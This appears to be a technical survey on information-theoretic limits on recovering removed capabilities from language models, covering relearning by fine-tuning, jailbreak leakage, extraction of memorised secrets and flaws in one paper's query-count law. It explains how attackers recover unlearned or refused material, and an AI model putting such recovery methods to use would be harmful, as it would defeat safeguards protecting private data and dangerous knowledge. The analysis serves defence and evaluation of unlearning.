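# Information-theoretic limits on recovering removed capabilities from language models

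## What is removed, what counts as a query, and when it counts as recovered

Machine unlearning methods change a trained model so that it no longer shows, or no longer contains, a chosen part of its training data. That part is called the forget set, and the rest is the retain set. The field grew out of privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to erasure, and a company that has trained a model on someone's records would rather not train a new one for every request. For large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, copyright disputes and dangerous knowledge are now also reasons for removal. Safety tuning, a related practice with a narrower aim, trains a model to refuse certain requests without trying to remove the knowledge behind the answers.

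An attacker can try to recover a removed capability by querying the model or training it further. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, can prove a minimum number of attempts, but only after someone defines what was removed, what counts as one attempt, and what counts as recovery. Published papers define these differently, so their query counts often cannot be compared.

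### Texts, facts and skills

Suppose a training corpus contained a customer's 16-digit number, with every digit random, and the developer has since tried to delete the number. (Real payment card numbers aren't fully random, since the last digit is a checksum.) This is the easiest kind of target to reason about, because only one string is correct and no other document helps anyone guess it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes requests to remove specific text sequences as the most common kind of unlearning request.

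Facts are harder to define, because an answer can be worded in many ways and one fact may imply another. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his books, quotations from them, or the film adaptations. Experimenters often avoid this problem by using invented people. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, and the task is to make a model forget some of the authors while retaining what it learned about the others.

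A skill cannot be specified as a list of sentences. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces from another company's system without permission and must later remove them. The model could refuse every question in that data set and still solve hard problems better than it would have without the traces. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes observed from latent information. Observed information, such as a particular paper on designing viruses, is in the training data, so a developer can delete it. Latent information, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule, consists of patterns the model learns across many documents, so deleting a document does not guarantee that the model loses it.

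The target, T, is what the attacker wants to recover. For the deleted number, T is a string with 10¹⁶ possible values. A skill has no agreed set of possible values, so researchers use a proxy, such as a score on test questions or a yes-or-no flag. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) uses a flag for jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw forbidden answers from a safety-tuned model. The attack succeeds if an automatic classifier marks the reply as harmful. This flag carries at most one bit, however long the harmful reply is, so the size of T in bits does not measure the damage.

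Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set, and would call the rest suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal. They have a point about the confusion between these terms, but the narrow meaning would exclude most of the models that attackers have tested, because most studies rely on empirical proxies and don't formally guarantee indistinguishability, as Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. The wider meaning is more useful for discussing attacks, provided that the discussion distinguishes a model that no longer shows a capability from one that no longer contains it.

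### Taking information out and putting it in

A prompt query is one input to a fixed model, together with everything the model returns, however many tokens long. The weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, do not change, and everything the attacker learns about the target comes from them.

Fine-tuning is further training. Each example the attacker supplies changes the weights, so information also passes from the attacker to the model. Natural measures of the amount of fine-tuning are the number of examples, tokens, or update steps. Recovery time is the number of steps until the model reaches a stated loss or accuracy.

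Both activities are called "relearning". In Kaneko and Baldwin's relearning attack, the attacker rewrites prompts until a fixed model reproduces a deleted Wikibooks article from its title. Xu and colleagues use the word for a brief fine-tuning run. A success means different things in the two cases. If an attacker trains a model on text that contains the 16-digit number, and the model then prints the number, the attacker has shown only that the model can learn the number from that text.

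*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the relearn set, which the attacker trains on, from the target set, which the attacker wants to recover. In one of its TOFU experiments, the target set was the full names of deleted authors, and the relearn set contained questions about the full names of different authors. Training on the relearn set still recovered the deleted names. Since the relearn set did not contain those names, the model's weights must still have held them.

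Neither count can be converted into the other. Xu and colleagues let their attacker train on as many examples as the forget set held. The examples came from the forget set itself, related retained data or unrelated text, and those from the forget set restored performance fastest. In models whose general performance had collapsed under unlearning, they report that jailbreak prompts and prompts with five worked examples from the forget set recovered nothing, but brief fine-tuning worked. Many failed prompts are therefore weak evidence about what a short training run would do.

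Which count deserves attention depends on the attacker's access.

| Access | What the attacker gets back | Count that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | One sampled reply per prompt | Prompt queries |
| Token probabilities | The reply and the probabilities of possible tokens | Prompt queries, each of which can reveal more |
| Visible reasoning | The reply and the intermediate text before it | Prompt queries, each of which can reveal more |
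| Fine-tuning service | Use of a model that the provider has trained on the attacker's examples | Examples or tokens supplied, then prompt queries |
| Open weights | The complete model | Examples, update steps and computing time |

An attacker who sees only text samples replies until the right string appears. If it appears in a single reply with probability q, then n independent replies contain it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) builds a measure on this formula. In one of its examples, Pythia 12B, an open model from 2023, completed a passage correctly 16.2% of the time, so an attacker would need about six tries on average, and 14 for a 90% chance of success. The usual test at the time took only the most likely token at each step, and it missed this passage.

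An attacker who sees token probabilities can measure how likely the model is to output a candidate without waiting for it to appear, even if the model would almost never print it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) assumes such an attacker, who also adapts each query to the earlier answers.

A provider can cap the number of prompts, and Hayes and colleagues suggest doing so to keep an attacker below the n prompts that extraction needs. The cap no longer applies once the weights are public. Only computing time then limits the number of prompts, and the relevant measure becomes how much training data and computation would bring the material back.

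### Bits, and a limit on what processing can add

Entropy measures the attacker's uncertainty before any query. For a target with possible values t it is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question with four equally likely answers has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result. The deleted 16-digit number has log₂ 10¹⁶, or about 53 bits. Entropy depends on what the attacker already knows, so for someone who has the first six digits from another source, the remaining ten have about 33 bits.

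Mutual information measures how much one observation Z lowers that uncertainty on average:

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z),

where H(T|Z) is the entropy that remains after the attacker has seen Z. A reply that rules out two of four equally likely options is worth 1 bit. A witness who reports a fair coin toss correctly 90% of the time gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per toss. Kaneko and Baldwin take Z to be everything that one query returns, so that I(Z;T) is the leakage per query.

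A model can have low average leakage and still reveal everything in a single reply. If it prints the whole 16-digit number once in a thousand replies and otherwise returns the same refusal, it leaks about 0.053 bits per query on average, but the reply containing the number reveals all 53 bits.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

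D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average evidence, in bits per observation, that favours P over Q when P is the source. It is 0.53 bits for the 90% coin against a fair one and 0.74 bits in the other direction, so the order matters. The 0.53 matches the witness above because mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the replies under each particular target and the replies overall. Comparing the two possible targets directly gives a different quantity. The witness says "heads" 90% of the time if the coin fell heads and 10% of the time if it fell tails, and the divergence between those two distributions is 2.54 bits, more than the 1 bit in the coin toss itself. Results about query counts use both quantities, which are not interchangeable.

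By the data-processing inequality, processing an observation cannot increase the information it carries about its source. The deleted number influenced the weights, the weights influence the replies, and the attacker works from the replies. An attacker who starts with no knowledge of the number therefore cannot extract more bits about it than the weights contain, whatever prompts or analysis they use.

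The same reasoning covers fine-tuning on data unrelated to the number. The new weights depend only on the old weights, the unrelated examples and chance, so if the digits appear more often than chance would produce, the old weights contained them. The argument fails if the examples carry information about the number, because the attacker then has a second source of that information.

The theorem is silent about effort. All 53 bits may sit in the weights without any affordable prompt bringing them out.

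### The reference that never had the material

Judging whether a model still contains removed material requires a clean model for comparison. This is usually a retrained reference model, produced by the same training procedure on the same data without the forget set. Training involves chance, so the reference is strictly a distribution of models, which is how *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) defines it. Comparing the unlearned model with retrained models shows whether it now resembles a model trained without the material, whereas comparing it with the original shows only how much unlearning changed it.

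A model that never had the material can also learn it during a relearning attack, so the reference is used to estimate how much of the gain is new learning rather than recovery. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, ran the same fine-tuning attack on unlearned models and on a retrained reference, using TOFU and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured recovery with an extraction score that rises as more of the deleted answers return. When the attacker trained on a mixture of forget and retain data, the reference's score rose from 0.064 to 0.071. The score of a model unlearned with RMU, a method that scrambles the internal activations for the forget set, rose from 0.105 to 0.742. The attack was too brief to teach the material to a model that had never seen it, so nearly all of the RMU model's gain must come from something that RMU left behind.

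A retrained model can also recover more than an unlearned one. *UNO* (2025) reports a test on image generators with 20 training examples and 50 update steps. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the retrained model produced more of the forgotten class after the attack than any of the unlearned models did. On CelebA, a set of faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one. These are single runs, but without the retrained model for comparison, someone might well have attributed the MNIST attack's success to leftover knowledge.

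Retraining a large model is very expensive, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* concludes that a retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for language models. Yoon and colleagues answer that retraining is still the right standard for a claim of removal, even though it is difficult, and that researchers can use a declared substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or the last checkpoint before the forget set entered training. Bogen and colleagues make the more basic objection that leaving out documents removes only what those documents said, and the model may still assemble similar content from the rest.

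That objection does not apply to a random number if no copy of it remains. A model retrained without the number holds zero bits about it and guesses it with probability 10⁻¹⁶. If a fact also appears in an encyclopedia, this retrained reference model will often answer correctly, so a correct answer from the unlearned model does not show that the fact was recovered. Recovery is measured by how much better the unlearned model does than the reference.

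### How much has to come back

An attacker must also set an error tolerance, ε, which is the probability of failure they will accept. Fano's inequality relates ε to the number of bits the attacker must collect. ε means little without a definition of failure, and definitions differ greatly in what they require of the attacker.

The strictest criterion for recovery requires the exact text, which for the deleted number means 53 bits. Yoon and colleagues used this criterion in the TOFU experiment with the authors' names, scoring a reply as correct only if it contained the exact full name.

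A looser criterion accepts partial overlap. Kaneko and Baldwin count a deleted article as recovered when its ROUGE-L similarity to the original reaches 0.80. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. An 80% rule applied digit by digit to the card number would accept any string with at least 13 of the 16 digits correct. There are 418,105 such strings, so the attacker needs about 34.5 bits to hit one of them for certain, more than a third less than exact recovery requires. But a card number with three wrong digits is useless, whereas 80% of a long article may be enough for an attacker or a copyright lawyer.

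Multiple-choice tests require far less information. If the true number appears among three decoys, 2 bits are enough to pick it every time. A model that picks correctly 35% of the time, where chance gives 25%, reveals about 0.04 bits per question if its errors fall evenly on the decoys. With enough questions, that result would be statistically significant and good evidence that some trace survives, but it falls far short of recovering the number.

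Changes in such scores can also mislead. A model that rises from 25% to 60% after fine-tuning gains more than one that rises from 45% to 60%, although both end with the same score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models' accuracy after the attack, on facts not in the attacker's training data.

Exposure is a finer measure based on ranks. Carlini and colleagues introduced it, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses it for fine-tuned language models. It ranks all K candidate strings by the probability the model gives them, from highest to lowest. If the true string has rank r, its exposure is log₂ K − log₂ r. A deleted number ranked first has an exposure of 53 bits. Ranked thousandth, it still has 43 bits, though the model may never print it in any realistic number of tries. A test that counts only exact output would then record a complete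 success for unlearning, even though an attacker with access to probabilities would have only a thousand candidates to check.

### Recovery without an answer key

The attacker still needs a way to tell which of those thousand candidates is right. Researchers have the original text and use it to judge success. Kaneko and Baldwin run a paraphrasing attack until it succeeds or reaches a limit, and for deleted articles success means similarity to the original. An attacker without the article cannot compute that similarity and would not know when to stop. Fine-tuning experiments have the same problem. Yoon and colleagues found that recovery of deleted answers fluctuates from one update to the next, and they report the best step, which an attacker without the answers could not identify.

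Some secrets can be checked without querying the model. Hayes and colleagues point out that a thief can test card numbers and phone numbers by other means, so a list of mostly wrong guesses is enough if one is correct. Without such a check, a thief left with a thousand equally plausible candidates still lacks about 10 bits of information, and by the data-processing inequality, further analysis of the same replies cannot supply them. In a theorem about query counts, the total information must include the answers from any outside check.

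The wrong candidates can look very convincing. Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in the training data of a small network. The trained network ranked it first among all possible nine-digit versions, about fifteen times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs in one digit. The other leading candidates were also slight variants. The gap in probability made the secret identifiable. Many unlearning methods reduce this gap by lowering the probability of the true text, and a near miss may then rank first.

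A model retrained without the deleted number may also answer with sixteen plausible digits when asked for it. Yoon and colleagues accept such inventions as a normal result of real removal. Asking again does not show whether the number was memorised or invented, because a model set to always choose the most likely token will repeat either one.

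## The basic limit: the bits in the secret against the bits in the answers

To recover a target, an attacker needs replies that together carry nearly as many bits about it as it contains. Fano's inequality turns this requirement into a minimum number of queries, even for an attacker who accepts some risk of failure. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) describes the inequality as the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving that a statistical task is impossible, and arguably still the most versatile.

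### From one guess to N queries

Suppose the target T is equally likely to be any of K values. The attacker sends N queries, receives replies Z₁ to Z_N, and then guesses T, with probability ε of being wrong.

Now imagine that a referee who knows T corrects the guess. The referee first announces whether it is right. This announcement is worth

h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits, which is never more than 1. If the guess is right, nothing remains to be learned. If it is wrong, K − 1 values remain, and naming the true one takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. A wrong guess happens only a fraction ε of the time, so the uncertainty left after the guess satisfies

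H(T|guess) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1).

This is Fano's inequality. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (Duchi and Wainwright, 2013) proves it formally by computing the joint entropy of the target and the right-or-wrong announcement in two ways and comparing the results.

Before the first query, the uncertainty was log₂ K bits. The guess must therefore carry at least log₂ K − h(ε) − ε log₂(K − 1) bits about the target. Rounding h(ε) up to 1 and K − 1 up to K gives a simpler, slightly weaker requirement of (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits. The attacker computed the guess from the replies, so by the data-processing inequality the replies together carry at least as much information about the target as the guess does.

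The last step goes from all the replies to a single one. If the replies are independent of each other given the target, their joint information cannot exceed the sum of what each carries alone. When no query leaks more than I bits, this gives

N · I ≥ (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1.

The joint information is usually smaller than the sum because replies overlap. For example, if two witnesses to the same coin toss are each right 90% of the time, each gives 0.53 bits alone, but together they give 0.74 bits rather than 1.06. Kaneko and Baldwin derive the same limit but write this step as an equality, which is false in general. The limit still holds, since a minimum needs only the inequality, but the error would mislead anyone who used the formula to predict how many queries an attack will take.

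### Sixteen digits at half a bit per query

The deleted 16-digit number has K = 10¹⁶ possible values, so log₂ K is 53.15 bits. An attacker who accepts a 10% chance of failure must collect at least 0.9 × 53.15 − 1 = 46.8 bits. If no reply leaks more than 0.5 bits, that takes at least 94 queries. The unrounded form of Fano's inequality gives 95, so the simplification makes little difference here.

An attacker who accepts a higher chance of failure needs fewer queries. At a 50% chance of failure, the minimum drops to 52. It can be this low even though half of a card number is useless to a thief, because mutual information is an average. A model that prints the whole number half the time and refuses otherwise leaks 26.6 bits per query, half the bits in the number, and gives the attacker a 50% chance of success with one prompt.

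An attacker can also need far more queries than the minimum. The model that prints the number once in a thousand replies leaks 0.053 bits per query, which gives a limit of at least 882 queries for 90% success, but the attacker needs 2,302. The formula adds 0.053 bits for every reply, even though printing the number a second time would give the attacker no new information.

All of this depends on knowing that the replies leak little. If the model might print the whole 53-bit number in one reply, the limit permits success after a single query. Even a four-token reply has room for the number, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to 15.6 bits per token. If the model could answer only yes or no, each reply could carry at most 1 bit, and the attacker would need at least 47 queries whatever the model contained. For free text, the ceiling on I must be established by other means, and an average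 over a few harmless-looking test prompts is not enough.

For a yes-or-no target, K is 2 and the simplified formula gives a negative number of bits, so Scarlett and Cevher recommend the unrounded form, which requires 1 − h(ε) bits. At ε = 0.1 that is 0.53 bits, or at least 54 queries if each leaks at most 0.01 bits. The requirement rises only to 1 bit as ε approaches zero. Fano's inequality alone is therefore not enough to derive Kaneko and Baldwin's law, in which the number of queries grows as log(1/ε) divided by the leakage per query.

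### Near misses and head starts

An attacker who can use an approximate answer needs fewer bits. Duchi and Wainwright extend the inequality to this case by replacing log₂ K with log₂(K/A), where a guess counts as correct for up to A different values of the target. In the referee argument, an acceptable guess may leave up to A values open, and the attacker doesn't need the log₂ A bits that would identify the true one. For the number with at most three wrong digits, A is 418,105, and the minimum number of queries at half a bit each falls from 94 to 61.

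Prior knowledge has a similar effect. When the attacker has side information U, the conditional entropy H(T|U) replaces log₂ K. If the attacker knows the first six digits of the card number, the minimum falls to 58 queries.

| What the attacker lacks | Bits in place of log₂ K | Minimum queries at 0.5 bits each, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 digits | 53.2 | 94 |
| Any string with at least 13 digits right | 34.5 | 61 |
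| Ten digits, with the first six known | 33.2 | 58 |
| The right one of 1,000 candidates | 10.0 | 16 |

Side information also changes how much a reply reveals, so the leakage has to be conditional on U as well. If a model prints the number in a perfect cipher, the reply reveals 53 bits to someone with the key and nothing to someone without it. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds on Bayes Risk in Decentralized Estimation* (Xu and Raginsky, 2016) accounts for this with a version of Fano's inequality in which both the prior uncertainty and the information gained depend on what the estimator already has.

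Prior knowledge can also be uncertain. Suppose a tip names one card number and is right half the time, with the remaining probability spread evenly over all the other numbers. The entropy is then 27.6 bits. The general form of Fano's inequality requires H(T) − h(ε) − ε log₂(K − 1) bits, which is 21.8 for 90% success, or 44 queries at half a bit each. Xu and Raginsky give another bound for unequal probabilities, which uses only the probability of the most likely value. That probability is one half here, and the bound gives no constraint. Both bounds are valid, so one can use whichever is larger.

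These corrections are hard to apply to ordinary prose. For a deleted article, Kaneko and Baldwin count every possible string of a given length as a possible target. Most of those strings are gibberish that no attacker would consider, so the entropy of a real article is far lower than log₂ K. Their experiments also accept any text with 80% overlap, and nobody has counted how many articles meet that threshold. Both facts reduce the number of bits an attacker needs by an unknown amount, so a minimum calculated from all possible strings would be too high.

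### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The derivation so far covers an attacker who writes every prompt in advance, but real attackers read the replies and revise their prompts. Kaneko and Baldwin's limit for K values assumes that the replies are independent and identically distributed given the target, which fits an attacker who keeps sending the same prompt. In one version of their paper, they also assume that each pair of target and reply is independent of the others. For a deleted number, this would mean that the number changes with every query, so earlier replies would be useless. The NeurIPS version does not state this assumption.

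They also state a theorem for adaptive attackers. It defines leakage as the most information that any single prompt yields, and the proof applies this maximum to every query in the sequence. A small example shows the problem with calculating the maximum from the attacker's initial beliefs.

Suppose a 30-bit secret consists of a random 10-bit password and 20 random bits of content. The model prints the password in response to one specific prompt. Any other prompt can include one guess at the password. The model prints the content if the guess is correct and refuses if it is wrong.

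At the start, a prompt asking for the password leaks 10 bits. A prompt containing a guessed password works once in 1,024 tries and leaks about 0.03 bits on average. Since no prompt leaks more than 10 bits at the start, the naive limit at ε = 0.1 requires 10N ≥ 0.9 × 30 − 1 = 26, or at least three queries. But the attacker can always succeed in two, by asking for the password and then sending it back.

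The second query leaks 20 bits because the attacker knows the password by then. Ten bits was the maximum only under the attacker's initial beliefs. Scarlett and Cevher warn that in adaptive sampling, a target that was uniform at the start may no longer be uniform given the chosen prompt, because the prompt depends on earlier replies, which depend on the target.

The repair begins with the chain rule for mutual information, which splits the total exactly:

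I(Z₁, …, Z_N; T) = Σ I(Z_n; T | Z₁, …, Z_{n−1}).

Each term measures what the next reply adds, given the beliefs that the attacker holds at that point. To put one ceiling on all the terms, one has to maximise the leakage over the prompts and also over every belief that the attacker could come to hold. For a fixed prompt, the maximum over beliefs is the channel capacity, the most information that one use of a communication channel can carry. If C is the largest capacity of any prompt, then

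N · C ≥ (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1

holds for adaptive attackers too. In the example C is 20 bits, to within a negligible fraction, and 26/20 rounds up to two queries, exactly what the attack takes.

The gap grows much wider if the attacker wants only the content. The target is then 20 bits, and the password is just other information the model contains. Under the initial beliefs, asking for the password leaks nothing about the target, and a guessed password leaks 20/1,024, or about 0.02 bits. The naive limit now requires 871 queries at ε = 0.1, but two are still enough. Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem formally excludes this case because it assumes that replies depend only on the prompt, the target and fresh randomness. A real model's replies depend on all of its weights, most of which are unrelated to the target and stay the same between queries. A safe ceiling must therefore account for what the attacker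 might learn about the rest of the model.

Language models may well contain arrangements of this kind. A model might continue a memorised passage only when the prompt includes the sentence before it, and some other prompt might draw out that sentence. Leakage measured on prompts without the sentence would then be a poor guide to what the attacker could learn from a second query. The capacity limit covers such cases, but it can be weak. If any prompt, combined with any attainable belief, makes the model print the full 16-digit number, C is at least 53 bits and the limit permits success in one query.

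### Earlier limits on questioning

The oldest version of the problem is the game of twenty questions, in which one player picks an item at random and the other identifies it with yes-or-no questions. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) starts from the basic result that any strategy that always finds the item needs, on average, at least as many questions as the entropy of the choice. The best strategy averages at most one question more than that. For the 16-digit number, its average is between 53.2 and 54.2 questions.

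*The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) considers an answerer who may lie up to k times. The best strategy needs roughly k · Σ p(t) log₂ log₂(1/p(t)) additional questions. For the card number, that is about 5.7 more questions for each permitted lie, because the questioner has to locate the lies as well as the number.

In noisy versions of the game, each answer has a fixed probability of being wrong. *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013) reports a result by Jedynak and colleagues that, when noise flips yes and no equally often, the best policy for minimizing the remaining entropy is to ask questions that split the current beliefs in half. If answers are right 90% of the time, each such question removes 0.53 bits.

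*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) proves, for a related problem, that the best question removes the same amount of entropy at every step, regardless of the earlier answers. This holds only if the questioner can invent a question with the ideal split and every answer passes through the same noise. The password model meets neither condition, since no prompt at the start divides the possible contents in half, and a prompt that at first reveals almost nothing later reveals 20 bits. An attacker has no guarantee that either condition holds for a language model.

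Xu and Raginsky study a problem closer to the attacker's. A processor observes data about an unknown quantity, compresses them into a message of b bits, and sends the message through a noisy channel to an estimator. The information that reaches the estimator cannot exceed the smallest of three amounts: the information the data contain about the quantity, the b bits of the message, and the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of times the processor uses it. A deleted number reaches an attacker by a similar route, from the training data into the weights and from the weights into the replies.

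Their main results concern Bayes risk, the smallest average error that any estimator can achieve. If the error is the number of wrong digits in the card number and the attacker has collected 10 bits, one choice of threshold in their formula gives a lower bound of 2.7 wrong digits on average. This bound is valid but loose. Ten bits is about the information in three digits, and an attacker who learned three digits outright and guessed the other 13 would get 11.7 wrong on average.

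The theory that Kaneko and Baldwin extend already allows the estimator to send feedback before each use of the channel, and it still limits the total information to capacity times the number of uses. They therefore undersell the earlier paper when they present their work as extending it from a single observation without feedback to a sequence of queries. In the earlier paper's setting, the sender knows the message and can adapt its coding to the feedback. An attacker has to choose prompts without knowing the target, a difference that Scarlett and Cevher point out for estimation problems in general. This puts the attacker in a weaker position than the sender, so the limit still applies.

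*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) applies Fano's inequality to private training data. In its attack game, a record contains one unknown attribute with M possible values. A developer trains a model on the record and public data. The attacker receives the trained model, including its weights, and guesses the attribute. The number of queries does not matter because the attacker has the weights.

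The protection comes from differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the resulting model much. A privacy parameter limits how much change is possible, and larger values mean weaker privacy. Guo and colleagues prove that the information the whole model carries about the attribute, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each), is at most the value of this parameter. The same limit therefore applies to any sequence of replies.

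A secret with more possible values can therefore tolerate a larger parameter. A random ten-digit number has an entropy of 23 natural units, so a parameter of 11.5 keeps the attacker's chance of success below about 53%. At that level, the same bound gives no guarantee for a yes-or-no fact. Guo and colleagues use a parameter of 23 as their example, but this equals the number's full entropy, so their bound does not rule out recovery with certainty. Their principle is sound, although the bound limits recovery only at smaller parameters.

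The researchers also checked how close attackers come to the bound. In a simulation with ten possible values, a mechanism reported the true value with some probability and a random one otherwise. Over 100,000 trials, the best possible guesser matched the bound when they calculated it from the exact mutual information. Fano's inequality can therefore be exact, at least where every wrong value is equally plausible.

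Guo and colleagues tested their bound on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it with privacy noise on one sentence containing a fictitious credit card number, represented by a single token drawn at random from 50,256. The attacker compared each token's log-probability before and after training and picked the one that had risen most. At a privacy parameter of 6, the bound limited the attacker's advantage over plain guessing to about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is certain recovery, but the simulated attacks did much worse than that. The researchers suspect that their general formula overstates how much information the noisy training lets through. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) continues the work on such limits.

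An ordinary unlearned model does not come with such a limit. The developer trained it on the number without noise and tried to remove the number afterwards, so any limit on what the weights still hold has to come from a proof about the removal method.

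## The proposed law that queries grow as log(1/ε) divided by leakage

Fano's inequality gives a minimum number of queries that depends on the size of the secret. Kaneko and Baldwin propose a simpler rule that leaves the size out. If no query leaks more than I bits, an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. At half a bit per query, that is 7 queries for a 10% chance of failure and 20 for a 0.1% chance. If the rule held, a provider could measure the leakage, choose an ε and read off a safe cap on the number of prompts.

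The rule is wrong as a general minimum on the number of queries. For a yes-or-no target with even odds, the number it gives is always enough for the attacker if the replies are independent, so a provider who capped queries just below that number could still let the attack succeed. For a long secret, the rule usually gives a true minimum, but a very low one. The calculations below are original except where credited to other papers, and most can be checked by hand.

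### The premises and the faulty step

The theorem holds for any prior distribution for T, any ε between 0 and 1, and an attacker who adapts each prompt to earlier replies. It assumes that each reply depends only on the prompt, the target and fresh randomness. The quantity I is the leakage of the most revealing prompt.

The proof starts from Fano's inequality and then uses the chain rule to limit the information in N replies to N · I bits. (For adaptive attackers, this limit needs the channel capacity in place of I.) Together these steps give

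N · I ≥ H(T) − H_err,

where H_err is the most uncertainty that a guess with error probability ε can leave. Kaneko and Baldwin then state that H_err is less than log₂(1/ε), and conclude that N · I is at least log₂(1/ε). The conclusion does not follow. Putting their estimate into the inequality gives N · I > H(T) − log₂(1/ε), a requirement that gets weaker as ε shrinks. The estimate also fails for long secrets. For the 16-digit number at ε = 0.1, H_err is 5.8 bits and log₂(1/ε) is 3.3.

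The theorem itself is false, not just its proof. If T is yes or no with equal probability, an attacker who guesses by tossing a coin achieves ε = 0.5 without any queries. The formula gives 1/I queries, or 100 if each query leaks 0.01 bits.

The preprint also assumes that the pairs of target and reply are independent, which conflicts with the rest of its text because the appendix holds T fixed throughout the attack. The NeurIPS version drops this assumption and, for targets with many values or a continuous range, keeps only the assumption that replies are independent given T. This makes the set-up coherent for recovering a deleted number, but both versions have the same faulty last step.

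The assumption they dropped suits a different problem, in which the attacker tries to make T come out as "yes" rather than guess it. Kaneko and Baldwin also describe T as something the attacker computes from the reply, such as whether a jailbreak worked, so T is new at each attempt. Their attacker fails if the desired value never appears.

Leakage is the wrong quantity for predicting how many queries an attacker needs. Suppose each attempt works independently with probability s, and the reply shows whether it worked. The leakage I is then the entropy of that outcome, h(s), which is 0.081 bits whether s is 1% or 99%. For a failure probability ε of 0.001, the formula therefore gives 124 attempts in both cases, but the attacker actually needs 688 attempts at 1% and two at 99%.

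### A yes-or-no target holds one bit

Suppose an attacker wants to learn a fixed T, such as whether a certain person's record was in the training data, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Fano's inequality requires only 1 − h(ε) bits, which is never more than 1. The proposed law requires log₂(1/ε) bits, which is about ten at ε = 0.001, even though T contains only one bit.

If the model always gives the right answer, I is 1 bit and one query is enough to determine T, but the formula gives 10 queries at ε = 0.001 and 20 at one in a million. Kaneko and Baldwin's appendix would exclude this model because it assumes that every reply has a nonzero probability under both values of T, as is true of language models' token probabilities. Adding a tiny amount of noise satisfies that assumption, but the formula is still wrong. If the model's answer is wrong once in 2,000 times, one query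 still achieves an error below 0.001, while the formula gives 11.

The underlying mistake is dividing log₂(1/ε), which measures evidence, by the mutual information I, which measures a fall in uncertainty. An attacker who is already 99% sure has little uncertainty left, so going from a 1% to a 0.1% chance of error removes only 0.07 bits of entropy. The same step raises the odds in favour of the right answer about tenfold, which is 3.3 bits of evidence.

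### Wald's sequential test

To show that an attacker can match their minimum, Kaneko and Baldwin use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The attacker keeps sending the same prompt and adds up the evidence. A reply z contributes

log₂ [p(z | yes) / p(z | no)]

bits, which is positive if the reply is likelier when T is yes and negative if it is likelier when T is no. The attacker stops when the total reaches log₂[(1 − ε)/ε] in either direction and guesses accordingly. If the replies agree, the test ends early, and if they conflict, it continues.

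By Wald's identity, the average total evidence when the test stops equals the average number of replies multiplied by the average evidence per reply. When T is yes, the average evidence per reply is D, the KL divergence of the replies under "yes" from those under "no". The test therefore takes about log₂(1/ε)/D queries on average, plus a few more because the total usually overshoots the threshold.

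Kaneko and Baldwin replace D with I. Their main text equates I with the average of the KL divergences in the two directions, and their appendix defines it as the average evidence per reply. Both are wrong, because I measures how far the replies under each answer diverge from the overall mix of replies, not from the replies under the other answer.

For a model that gives the wrong answer 11% of the time, I is 0.50 bits but D is 2.35 bits in either direction. D can't be the amount of information one reply carries about a one-bit target, because that amount is at most one bit.

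At ε = 0.001 the threshold is 9.96 bits, and every reply moves the total up or down by 3.02 bits. The attacker therefore stops once one answer has come up four more times than the other. This takes 5.1 queries on average, compared with the formula's 20, and the final guess is wrong about once in 4,300 attacks.

That comparison makes the theorem look slightly worse than it should, because the theorem concerns a number of queries fixed in advance rather than an average. But even with a fixed number, an attacker who takes a majority vote needs only 11 replies to get the error below 0.001. A provider who capped this model at 19 prompts, believing the attacker needed 20, would have set the cap far too high.

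The table compares four models at ε = 0.001. T is yes or no with even odds, and the replies are independent given T.

| Model's replies | I (bits) | Fano minimum | Average when the attacker can stop early | Number fixed in advance | log₂(1/ε)/I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong 11% of the time | 0.50 | 2 | 5.1 | 11 | 20 |
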